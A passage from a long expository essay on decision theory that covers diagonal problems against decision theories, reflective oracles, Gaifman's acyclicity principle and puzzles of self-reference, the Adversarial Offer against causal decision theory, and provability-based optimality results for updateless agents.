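According to the paper, the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model assumes that the reward for an action doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought it was to take that action. This assumption is hard to defend if the agent is part of the world and others can study it.

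### Followers who differ by one bit

The bound of 1/*n* assumes that the real follower chooses with the same probabilities as the simulated one. Followers with a random bit in their source code can avoid this bound, because some always take box 1 and the rest always take box 2.

In *sneaky strategies for tdt*, the followers can leave their code unchanged. Each one applies a standard scrambling function to its own source code and always takes box 1 or box 2, depending on the first bit of the result. If Omega simulates one follower, the money must be in one of those two boxes. A real follower that doesn't know which program Omega simulated wins half the time, and no rival does better.

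Omega can defeat this strategy by publishing the simulated program and showing the simulated follower the same text. A follower whose code matches the published program does best by choosing uniformly at random, which wins 10 per cent of the time. The money is in box 1 as a result, and followers with different code can take it.

Omega can also simulate many different followers of TDT and put the prize in the box that they are least likely to take as a group. None of them can then do better than choosing uniformly at random, and rivals take box 1. The follow-up describes a version that doesn't mention TDT, in which Omega samples agents from its best forecast of future populations. If most of those agents follow TDT, followers of TDT have the same difficulty.

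The followers' chances depend heavily on what Omega tells the simulated follower. Two commenters on the follow-up considered a version in which Omega picks a follower at random, tells the real agent which one it picked, and tells the simulated follower about yet another randomly chosen program. Suppose each follower uses its source code to compute an "unlucky number" from 1 to 10, and is always least likely to take the box with that number. The money is then in the simulated follower's unlucky box.

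Nine times out of ten, the real follower has a different unlucky number, so it can take the box with the money almost every time. If the two share an unlucky number, the real follower has to keep its chance of taking that box just below 10 per cent, because otherwise the box would not be the one it is least likely to take. Its overall chance of winning is close to

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91 per cent.

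If Omega instead runs the chosen follower many times and tells it about a different program each time, followers can almost always win. Each follower then needs to take its unlucky box only slightly less often on average, and can usually take it even when the simulated follower has the same unlucky number.

None of these strategies helps a follower if Omega simulates its exact program with exactly the same information, because the 1/*n* bound then applies again.

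### Oracles that answer at random

A theory also needs a reason to recommend a random choice, and CDT is at best indifferent between flipping a coin and choosing an option outright. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how random choices can come from the predictions themselves.

They consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, which here answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?" M may consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

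- If the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

Each question gets a fresh answer, so somebody who asks the same question twice may get a yes and a no.

Let L be a program that queries an oracle about whether L will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong about L, just as H was wrong about the contrary program C. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability *x*, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

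1. If *x* is below 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so *x* is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If *x* is above 1/2, L outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so *x* is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If *x* is exactly 1/2, L outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, and it can answer yes half the time.

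*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same example to show that every reflective oracle must answer L's question with probability 1/2.

A graph shows why the third rule helps. The horizontal axis is the probability that L outputs 1, and the vertical axis is the probability of a yes. The first two rules give a flat line at 0 that jumps to 1 at the halfway point. L's behaviour gives a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right, which passes through the gap left by the jump. The third rule fills that gap with a vertical line, so the two graphs cross in the middle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs at once. They use an infinite version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. John Nash had used the original theorem to prove that games have equilibria.

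A follower of CDT can choose between two options by asking the oracle a single question. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the payoffs that options 0 and 1 would cause. Let E be a program that works out both payoffs and then outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2.

If the payoffs are uncertain, E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when option 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes option 1 if the answer is yes and option 0 otherwise. For example, suppose option 0 pays $20 and option 1 pays $15, scaled to 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. If the options are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then chooses at random without having to prefer a random choice.

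E can work out the payoffs even if they depend on other agents who consult the same oracle. Each agent asks one question and stops, so they don't get stuck simulating each other the way the two programs in matching pennies did. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain if only that player changed strategy. In matching pennies, each shows heads half the time.

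### What the oracle does for D(T)

Suppose the preparer in D(CDT) uses the same oracle as the follower. The preparer asks the oracle whether the follower takes the opaque box with probability greater than 1/2, then leaves the box empty if the answer is yes and puts $2,000 in it if the answer is no.

The follower must take the opaque box exactly half the time. If they took it more often, it would certainly be empty, and CDT would recommend the other box. If they took it less often, it would certainly be full, and CDT would recommend taking it. CDT permits choosing at random only if the boxes are worth the same on average, so the oracle must answer yes to the preparer's question half the time. The opaque box is then worth $1,000 on average, and everyone averages $1,000 whichever box they take.

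Without the oracle, CDT had no stable verdict, because the preparer emptied the box when CDT permitted either choice. The oracle prevents the preparer from applying that rule, because its answer is random at the point where the rule would matter.

This works in other problems too. A follower of CDT who uses the oracle always takes an option with the highest expected payoff, given how the preparer actually fills the boxes. Rivals whose boxes are filled in the same way can't do better on average. They also can't find out which answer the preparer got, because the oracle answers each question afresh. Asking twice doesn't help the preparer. If the preparer empties the opaque box only after two yeses, the oracle answers yes about 71 per cent of the time, and the box is still empty half the time.

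A reflective oracle therefore removes diagonal problems that work by contradicting a prediction, as long as the preparer must get that prediction from the same oracle. It doesn't help a theory whose verdict is stable but bad. Followers of Always Transparent take the opaque box with probability 0, so the preparer gets a definite no and fills the box, and rivals get $2,000.

If FDT is allowed to recommend probabilities, it does somewhat better than Always Transparent against this preparer. Its followers can take the opaque box slightly less than half the time, which guarantees that the box is full, and average almost $1,500. Rivals who always take the opaque box still get $2,000.

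The oracle also doesn't help against a preparer who can recognise an exact tie. If Omega knows the exact probability that followers will choose each option, it can apply the ten-box rule, and followers again win at most 1/*n* of the time. L's trick shows that no program using the oracle can recognise ties for every other such program. But if followers just toss ordinary coins, Omega may be able to read the exact probabilities from their code.

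No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, so a theory that relies on one does not meet the premise that a program can compute its verdict. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though it may never be able to determine that the guesses have settled. These oracles are less powerful than the halting oracle in Slepnev's model, because their random answers give too little information to decide which programs halt.

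*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a definition covering programs that may never finish. If a program has some chance of running forever, the oracle treats that probability as divided between the outputs 0 and 1 in some consistent way. A preparer could therefore get an answer about U, which never finishes on its own diagonal problem.

The protection also depends on everyone using the same oracle. The conclusion of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this assumption critical and hard to justify. It is especially hard to justify in a diagonal problem, because the preparer may use any method that works and has no reason to choose one that lets the follower do as well as everyone else.

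## Rewards for irrational choice and the proposal to bar self-reference from deliberation

In the diagonal problems so far, the preparer consults a particular theory. In an older kind of problem, people are rewarded for choosing irrationally, with no reference to any particular theory. This seems to leave them no rational option, whichever decision theory is correct. If there is a good reason to ignore such an offer, the same reason might allow a follower of T to ignore the rule for filling the boxes in D(T).

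Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) describes a man called Adam who may take one box or two, each containing $10. Before Adam chooses, Mr Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam is sure that Mr Z. is honest, reasons perfectly and knows everything relevant.

Without the promised bonus, Adam should take both boxes. Taking one box therefore looks irrational, and with the bonus it would pay $110. But if he takes one box because he expects $110, he is acting sensibly, so he doesn't earn the bonus and gets $10. He could then take both boxes as the irrational option, but if he does this because he expects $120, he is again choosing what he thinks is best, and he gets only $20. Whichever he chooses, he will immediately wish he had done the opposite.

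Here a choice is irrational if the agent believes that some alternative is better. Gaifman also considers a weaker fault, in which the agent lacks the belief that no alternative is better. Someone with no opinion about which option is best has the weaker fault but isn't irrational. Adam's reasoning loops in the same way whichever of the two Mr Z. means.

### The Liar and the rationality gap

Gaifman compares Adam's difficulty to the Liar paradox. Let *s* be the sentence "*s* is not true". If *s* is true, then it isn't true, and if it isn't true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true. One response is to put *s* in a truth-value gap, where it is neither true nor false. But a sentence in the gap isn't true, so *s* still describes itself correctly and seems to be true. Philosophers call this objection the Strengthened Liar.

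Adam can go through the same stages. He works out that he can't earn the bonus with any choice he reaches by reasoning, so the words "rational" and "irrational" in the promise don't apply to his choices. Gaifman calls this a "rationality gap". Adam then forgets about the bonus and decides to take both boxes. But if that is now the only rational choice, taking one box is irrational and seems to pay $110 again.

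Gaifman's answer to the Strengthened Liar is that *s* could only ever have been a gap. It has no truth conditions, so we can't ask whether they hold. Similarly, Adam has to treat the promise as giving him nothing to reason about. If he merely concludes that he can't meet its condition, that conclusion restarts the circular reasoning. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because if tossing is rational, it earns no bonus and is worth $15 on average, so taking both boxes is better.

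Some people told Gaifman that the game is badly specified, because Adam wins if and only if he tries not to win. Gaifman replies that this would follow only if a rational Adam had some way of getting the $100. Adam has none, but he still has two options, and the one that pays $20 is better than the one that pays $10.

The comparison with the Liar fails once Adam has chosen, because Mr Z. can then easily check whether Adam acted irrationally, whereas nobody can ever evaluate *s*. If Adam takes one box on a whim, while believing that both would be better, he gets $110. Gaifman accepts this, and adds that Adam will probably be surprised. The bonus goes to people who don't reason their way to it. Gaifman compares this to the sentence "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone except the philosopher G. E. Moore can coherently assert. Lucas had the same trouble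 with the sentence that named him.

The circularity disappears if we name a theory. Suppose Mr Z. pays the $100 to anyone who makes a choice that a specific computable theory T does not permit in this very situation.

| What T permits | Payoff for one box | Payoff for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| only one box | $10 | $120 |
| only two boxes | $110 | $20 |
| either | $10 | $20 |

This is a diagonal problem with different sums of money. In each row, T permits the worse choice, and everyone can work out which row they are in. People can collect the bonus without acting on a whim, since they can choose the option because it pays more. The new version also treats everyone who makes the same choice alike. The original is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition, because one person gets $110 and another gets $10 for taking the same box for different reasons.

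### Cassandra's second prediction

The same circle can arise when nobody mentions rationality. In another of Gaifman's cases, Eve's friend Clive asks her to lend him $1,000 for a couple of weeks and offers her $500 in interest. Eve is inclined to agree. She then meets Cassandra, who has an impressive record of predicting what people will do. Cassandra warns her that Clive probably won't keep his promise. Cassandra also predicts that Eve, being a good soul, will lend him the money anyway, and Eve learns of this prediction too.

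Eve averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra more weight the better her record is. The utility of refusing the loan is 0.

| | Utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability | Average with weight 0.8 on Cassandra | Average with weight 0.7 on Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
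| Clive never repays | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| **Expected utility of lending** | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | 0.36 |

Cassandra's weight is 0.8 when Eve starts to deliberate, so lending is worth −0.86 and Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction false and reduce Cassandra's weight to 0.7. Lending would then be worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. But if Eve lends, the second prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should have refused.

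This requires a single prediction to make a large difference. If *w* is Cassandra's weight, lending is worth 8.9 − 12.2*w*, which is zero when *w* is about 0.73. If Cassandra's record were so long that one failure only reduced her weight from 0.8 to 0.79, Eve could refuse the loan and have no reason to change her mind.

A cruder way of using experts has the same effect. Suppose Eve takes the advice of anyone who has made at least five predictions and got at least 80 per cent of them right. Otherwise she follows her own inclination, which is to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, so Eve should have followed her inclination. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record rises to eight out of nine, so Eve should have taken her advice.

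Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't let Cassandra guide a choice and also use that choice to test Cassandra. She should therefore leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse the loan. The failed prediction still goes into Cassandra's record, where Eve can use it next time. He concludes that Eve has no rational ground for regret.

Gaifman's rule has a slightly uncomfortable consequence. If Clive makes the same request the next day, Cassandra's weight will be 0.7 and Eve should lend him the money, although she has learned nothing new about him. She can foresee this when she refuses. The rule breaks the circle by making her set aside a fact about Cassandra's reliability that she would use the next day.

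### Reasons that refer to the choosing

Both solutions rest on a general rule that Gaifman calls the acyclicity principle. He writes a decision in the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A is something the agent can bring about. The principle allows R to refer to any of the available options, but not to refer essentially to the agent's choosing among them. A reference is essential if the agent can't restate the reason without it. Russell's theory of types, which kept certain propositions from referring to themselves, was a model for the principle.

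Gaifman allows one exception, for signalling. Suppose you meet a friend at the airport, although she could easily get into town alone, because you want her to know that you chose to come. Your reason refers to your own choosing, but only as something she will learn about. This exception would let Adam try to trick a less perceptive Mr Z. If Adam had secretly heard about the bonus, he could take one box to look irrational, though this would not fool someone who knew exactly why he did it.

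Gaifman thinks the principle follows from what it is to act for a reason, and isn't merely a cure for paradoxes. If someone offers you $100 to open a window, you can open it for the money. If the offer is instead for *choosing* to open the window, all you can do is open it in a way that looks deliberate, because you can't bring about your own reasons in order to have them.

He supports this with a version of Adam's problem that creates no paradox, in which Mr Z. promises the $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes, expects $120 and gets it, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take the second box. If he had to pay a locksmith $11 to open it, he shouldn't pay that to get the $10 inside. If he paid in the hope of securing the bonus, he would be acting irrationally and would lose it.

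In the original problem, Adam's simple reason to take both boxes is that $20 is more than $10. The reason against is that *choosing* both for that reason would be rational, and would therefore forfeit a bonus he could get by taking one. This second reason refers to the choosing itself, so the principle rules it out. Only the simple reason is left, so Adam takes the $20.

The principle also rules out an argument that appeals to supporters of logical decision theories. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, one twin might think, "We reason alike, so if I choose to cooperate, he will choose to cooperate for the same reasons." Gaifman objects that this reasoning refers to the twin's own choosing and defeats itself, because once the twin is convinced that his brother will cooperate, he does better by defecting. A follower of FDT would reply that this wrongly holds the brother's choice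 fixed, so the two sides disagree about more than self-reference.

Gaifman would accept an argument for cooperating that started from observed facts about what the two players do and left out their reasons. For a similar reason, he takes one box in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. A player who has seen one-boxers always find the money and two-boxers always find nothing can't honestly judge that the choice has no bearing on what is in the box, even though its contents were fixed beforehand. Gaifman predicts that he and many people he knows would soon switch to one-boxing in such a world, and suspects that David Lewis would too.

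### Predicting one's own choice

Gaifman derives from the principle two earlier claims about deliberation, made by the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Levi held that people can't know what they will choose while they are still deliberating, because knowing it would end the deliberation. Spohn went further and held that they shouldn't assign any probabilities to their options, and Levi came to agree. Both claims follow because an estimate of how likely you are to choose A refers to your choosing it.

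The chicken rule also blocks self-prediction, but does so by making the agent take any action its proof system rules out. Levi and Spohn think an agent should not be predicting its own choice at all while it deliberates.

Włodek Rabinowicz summarises and criticises one of their arguments, about betting, in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* On a common view, the odds at which you will bet on something show how probable you think it is. Suppose Adam has no offer from Mr Z. and can bet that he will take just one box. A $5 bet that returns $12 would raise the value of taking one box from $10 to $17, still less than $20, so he should decline it. A $50 bet that returns $120 has the same odds but raises the value to $80, so he should accept it and take one box. His willingness to bet depends on how much he stands to gain, not on the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability.

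They also argue that such probabilities would be useless. EDT's formula for the value of an option contains the probability of each state given the option, but not the probability of the option itself. As long as each option has a nonzero probability, we can change that probability without changing the values the agent compares.

That argument works for EDT, but CDT can make use of these probabilities. In Death in Damascus, the man's estimate of how likely he was to stay determined which city looked safer. Rabinowicz doesn't think Levi and Spohn have made a compelling case. He distinguishes the weak thesis that deliberating agents don't give their options a probability of exactly 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that they give them no probabilities. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the general idea but considers even this version of the weak thesis false. In *Deliberation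 welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek tries to rebut most of the arguments for the idea and suggests several theoretical uses for the probabilities it forbids.

For agents who do use probabilities, Gaifman turns the principle into an equation. If the agent judges that choosing X has no bearing on an event Y, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y).

This looks trivial, but the agent first has to decide which events the choice has a bearing on, and then has to make the probabilities fit. If they don't fit, they contain a hidden forecast of the choice, because the laws of probability imply that

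P(Y) − P(Y | ¬X) ≤ P(X) ≤ 1 − (P(Y) − P(Y | X)).

Suppose a follower of T thinks the opaque box in D(T) is 70 per cent likely to be full, but certain to be empty if they take it. The right-hand side is then 1 − (0.7 − 0) = 0.3, so they are committed to thinking they have at most a 30 per cent chance of taking the opaque box. This limit follows from their other beliefs, even if they never meant to predict their choice.

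A puzzle from the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows why one might want to keep such forecasts out of deliberation. Roy Sorensen presents it in his book *Blindspots* (1988), in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Rational Self-Denial*. You must take one of two boxes, A or B. A demon whose predictions are usually right has put $1,000 in the box he predicted you wouldn't take. The boxes are equally good choices until someone adds a small bonus for taking B, which seems to make B the only rational choice. But if B is the only rational choice, you can expect the demon to have predicted it and put the money in A, so you should take A. Sorensen then raises the bonus to $900 and asks whether it wouldn't be irrational to take A and give up a certain $900.

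Under CDT it might not be. If you are 99 per cent sure that the demon predicted B, then A is worth $990 and B is worth $10 + $900 = $910. The two are equally good when you are 95 per cent sure. EDT recommends B, because someone who takes A will probably find nothing.

If you can't use predictions of your own choice, you can't argue from "B is rational" to "I will take B" and then to "the money is in A". The boxes are evenly matched apart from the bonus, so you take B. This seems right if the bonus is $900. If it is $1, you will almost certainly leave with $1, while a coin toss that the demon couldn't foresee would be worth $500.50 on average. Gaifman does allow an agent to choose a coin toss, and treats how the coin lands as part of carrying out that choice. But the reason for preferring the coin is that the demon can foresee any other way of choosing, and it isn't clear how much of this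 reasoning the principle permits.

### The crocodile's promise

Stamatios Gerogiorgakis, a philosopher at the University of Erfurt, argued in 2016 that an agent can obey the principle and still end up in a rationality gap. He used a puzzle that goes back at least to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of Aristotle's time, and is explained in Spalding's *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox* (2025). A crocodile seizes a child and promises the parents that it will return the child if they correctly predict whether it will do so, and otherwise eat the child.

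If the parents predict that the crocodile will return the child, it can keep its promise either way, because returning the child makes the prediction correct and eating the child makes it wrong. If they predict that it will eat the child, it can't keep its promise. Eating the child would make the prediction correct, so it should have returned the child, and returning the child would make the prediction wrong, so it should have eaten the child. Gerogiorgakis points out that this differs from the Liar, because the loop arises only if the parents make the pessimistic prediction.

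Gerogiorgakis turns the puzzle into a game in which each side has two strategies. In the game's Nash equilibrium, the parents predict the worst and the crocodile chooses to eat the child. He says the parents won't regret their prediction, whatever the crocodile chooses. They can settle on it by comparing outcomes, without referring to their own choice or estimating how likely they are to make it, so they comply with both Gaifman's principle and Spohn's thesis. But their prediction sets off the loop in which the rational choice becomes irrational, then rational again, and so on. He considers this a counterexample to Gaifman's solution.

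The example shows that restricting people's reasons doesn't always leave them with a rational option, but the fault seems to lie in the promise rather than in how the parents deliberate. After the pessimistic prediction, the crocodile can't keep its promise, so the parents' payoff is undefined. The glass-box version of D(T) discussed earlier has the same defect, since nobody could prepare the box correctly.

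We can repair the game by stipulating what the crocodile does when it can't keep its promise. If it eats the child in that case, the parents should predict that it will return the child, since that at least gives the child a chance. If it returns the child in that case, they should predict that it will eat the child. Both versions remove the loop, so the parents can choose well without a principle about self-reference.

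### Applying the principle to D(T)

Each box in D(T) contains a definite amount of money, so the difficulty can't be an undefined payoff. The rule for filling the boxes refers to what T permits, not to anyone's choosing. A follower of a rival theory can run T's program, find, for example, that it permits only the transparent box, and infer that the opaque box contains $2,000. They take the opaque box because $2,000 is more than $1,000. This reason doesn't refer to their own choosing, so it satisfies the principle, and they earn more than a follower of T.

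Someone who follows T can also use what T permits to predict their own choice. Whether the principle lets them use the rule depends on how they use it. Someone who follows EDT and hasn't yet worked out its verdict might think, "If I take the opaque box, EDT must permit it, so the box will be empty." This argument draws a conclusion about the program from the agent's own choosing, and it can't be restated without referring to that choosing. If the follower judges that nothing they do now bears on the program's verdict, the principle bars the argument. The opaque box should then seem just as likely to be full whether or not they take it.

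But a follower of T can also run the program, as the rival's follower did. Their reason for taking the opaque box is then a fact about a calculation, which can be stated the same way whoever is choosing. Gaifman allows something similar. He imagines slowly calculating which of two options is better when a friend who calculates faster tells him, "I know you'll choose A". He can rely on what she says and choose A, because she has only finished his calculation for him. So on a literal reading, the principle doesn't stop a follower of T from using the rule.

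This doesn't help T, because the rule gives the follower a good reason to take the box that T forbids, and a person who acts on that reason isn't following T.

A defender of T could read the principle more strictly. Gaifman fulfilled the forecast his friend gave him, while the follower of T would use a forecast as a reason to do the opposite. Perhaps T's verdict should therefore be treated as the follower's own act of choosing. The follower would then have to ignore the rule, just as Adam ignores the promise, and choose between $1,000 and a box whose contents they can't reason about.

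T still has to permit some option in that situation, so the proof by cases applies as before. The strict reading limits what a follower of T may think about while deliberating, but the preparer responds only to which options T permits.

A follower of T also cannot excuse the loss as Adam can. Adam misses the bonus because only people who act against their own judgement receive it, and he can reasonably decline to become one of them. In D(T), by contrast, a follower of the rival theory takes the opaque box for a good reason, expects $2,000, gets it and has nothing to regret.

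The principle also weakens another defence of T, Skalse's suggestion that the two agents might face different problems because agents who know their own theories disagree about how likely each state is given each action. If neither agent may treat their own choice as evidence about T's verdict, this disagreement disappears. On the strict reading, they differ in another way, because only one may use the rule. But both know that the rule is true, and it would be odd to say that they face different problems because one of them has to disregard it.

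Gaifman allows people to have norms on several levels, as long as each norm applies only to levels below its own. A second-level theory could therefore use T's verdict on D(T) without referring to its own verdict, but that theory would just be the patched theory T+ again.

Gaifman's argument for taking one box in the repeated Newcomb's problem doesn't help T either. Suppose T permits only the transparent box, and its followers watch other people play D(T) every day. Everyone who takes the opaque box leaves with $2,000, and everyone who takes the transparent box leaves with $1,000. If T lets its followers learn from this record, it may eventually permit them to take the opaque box. But the preparer works out T's verdict each morning from the same record, and leaves the opaque box empty on the day T permits it.

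## What can be required of a decision theory instead

If D(T) is fair, we can't require a decision theory to do at least as well as every rival in every fair problem. But we can require less, and some weaker requirements rule out theories that seem bad without ruling out every theory.

### Not paying to lose

One modest requirement is that people who can walk away at no loss shouldn't choose an option that loses them money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a case they call the Adversarial Offer to argue that CDT violates this requirement.

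A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right, and she can foresee the result of any coin he might toss.

A box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so buying one is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. Under EDT, he should therefore decline.

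Under CDT, the buyer evaluates each box using the probabilities he has before taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2. Then box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so he must give at least one box a probability of 0.5 or more of being full. His expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so according to CDT he should buy. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

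The preparer in D(CDT) had to know the agent's probabilities, but this seller doesn't, because CDT recommends buying a box whatever the buyer believes. She doesn't have to predict well either. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can use prizes of $2.10. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

A longer version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money.

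This is the kind of voluntary loss that troubles Oesterheld and Conitzer more than earning less than a rival. Anyone who can predict followers of CDT slightly better than chance can profit from the Adversarial Offer, unlike the preparer in D(T), who has to pay for the prizes. So people have a reason to make the offer, whereas a two-boxer can say that nobody will ever meet Newcomb's predictor and that being wrong about that problem therefore hardly matters.

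To test the requirement on D(T), we need to add a price. Suppose the preparer offers a single opaque box for $500, and has put $2,000 in it unless T permits buying the box.

| What T permits | The box contains | Gain from buying | Gain from declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| only buying | nothing | −$500 | $0 |
| only declining | $2,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| either | nothing | −$500 | $0 |

A theory that permits only declining meets the requirement, even though a rival can make $1,500. FDT permits only declining, and so does EDT for someone who hasn't yet worked out its verdict. CDT recommends buying if the agent thinks the box has more than a 25 per cent chance of being full, and the agent then loses $500. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out the requirement, because a theory can always keep its followers from losing money, even when they miss a possible gain. But the requirement is very weak,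 since a theory that turns down every offer meets it.

A defender of CDT might say that a real follower of CDT would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are predictable, and mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, after about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61 per cent more than it had lost. CDT also never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and a seller who sees the buyer toss one could empty both boxes. Requiring a ratifiable option doesn't help, because there isn't one. If the buyer settles on declining, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better, and if he settles on one box, the other looks better.

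They find another change to CDT more promising. The buyer could keep several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Either box might be empty, so he declines to buy one, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In D(T), a theory that works this way takes the certain $1,000, and the preparer has filled the other box. The theory passes the test of not paying to lose, but a rival still earns more.

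### Doing as well as anyone, given the right axioms

Contributors to the forum where the argument began proved that a version of updateless decision theory meets a much stronger requirement. Their agent searches for proofs in the same order as the optimistic agent described earlier, starting with the best possible outcome.

The theorem covers problems in which S can prove that any two agents who take the same option get the same outcome. This condition, called provable extensionality, is a formal version of fairness. If S is sound, then:

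For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom such that the agent, using S plus that axiom, gets the best outcome anyone can get in that problem.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a problem of this kind, each option leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. The axiom we add lists the true outcome of every option, so the agent can prove that the best option leads to the best outcome. It can't prove that any option leads to a better one, because it would then take that option and, since all its axioms are true, get more than anyone can get.

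This seems to contradict the diagonal argument, since D(T) is provably extensional. If T is the version of the agent that uses S alone, it takes the transparent box, and the missing axiom is "the opaque box contains $2,000". An agent with that axiom takes the $2,000, but it follows a different theory, which has its own diagonal problem and needs another axiom there. So for every such problem, some version of the agent does as well as possible, but no single version does so in all of them.

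For problems that we can state in the logic of provability, the extra axiom can be a sufficiently strong consistency statement from the series that began with Con(S), so it doesn't have to mention boxes. Adding statements from the same series made it possible to collect the money in the problem with O, one system at a time.

Another version of the theorem compares the agent with a particular rival. The agent does at least as well as any rival theory of the same general kind, provided that the agent's axioms prove what the rival will choose and get. One contributor had suggested this standard, arguing that a rival who beats T must think longer than T, and so wins by knowing more rather than by choosing more wisely.

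T meets this standard in D(T), but only because the condition never applies to a successful rival. If S proved that a rival takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, T could prove that it would get $2,000 by doing the same. T would then take the opaque box. The box would therefore be empty, and S would have proved something false.

### When the predictor relies on proofs

Provable extensionality excludes few diagonal problems. It allows any problem in which the preparer runs a fixed target theory and fills the boxes based on the result, including the two-box problem from 2012. It even allows Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running the visitor's program.

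It does exclude problems in which the payoff depends on what somebody can *prove* about the visitor. Two visitors might both take the left box even though S can prove this about only one of them, and a predictor who relies on proofs would treat them differently. The guessing contest is excluded if its predictor relies on proofs.

Another contributor showed that the optimality result fails for such problems, using a pair of them. In each, the agent chooses left or right. One pays a prize if S proves that the agent goes left, and the other pays a prize if S proves that the agent goes right. Always going left wins in one, and always going right wins in the other. But no theory whose choices depend only on what is provable can win both prizes:

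1. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every question of the form "Is this provable?" would have the answer yes. The theory would then make the same choice in both problems.
2. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is inconsistent, the theory makes the same choice in both problems".
3. If the theory won both prizes, S would prove that it goes left in one problem and right in the other.
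4. S would then prove its own consistency, which a consistent S can't do.

Neither problem names a target theory, so the two problems aren't a diagonal argument against one theory. They are an obstacle only for theories that learn about their situation from what is provable. An ordinary program could read the text of each problem, work out which direction earns the prize and go that way. S could check what that program does, so the program would win both prizes.

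A natural repair is to let the agent use stronger axioms as its search goes on, so that later stages can assume the consistency of the systems used in earlier ones. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* calls this "escalating" UDT. Even a system well up the series of consistency statements can't always predict such an agent. In problems where the payoff depends on that system's predictions, an agent that always takes the same option can do better than the escalating one.

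### Learning which promises to believe

The requirements so far apply to single choices. Oesterheld and colleagues propose one for the agent we met earlier, which faces a long series of decisions and tests hypotheses that recommend options and promise rewards. In each round the agent states an estimate *e* of the reward it will get, and then gets a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

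- **No overestimation.** The average of *e* − *r* over all rounds so far does not stay above zero by any fixed amount as the rounds go on.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than *e* infinitely often, the agent must follow its recommendation in infinitely many test rounds, and the total of reward minus promise over those tests must fall without limit.

These conditions depend only on the rewards the agent actually receives, not on what it would have received from another option. This makes a large difference in D(T).

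Suppose the agent plays D(T) every day, with its own program as the target, and count $2,000 as a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the transparent box and predicts a reward of 1/2. That prediction is correct whenever the agent takes the box, so no series of tests can count against the hypothesis, and the agent must estimate its reward at 1/2 or more in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, it must earn at least 1/2 on average in the long run. The opaque box is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the transparent box in nearly every round.

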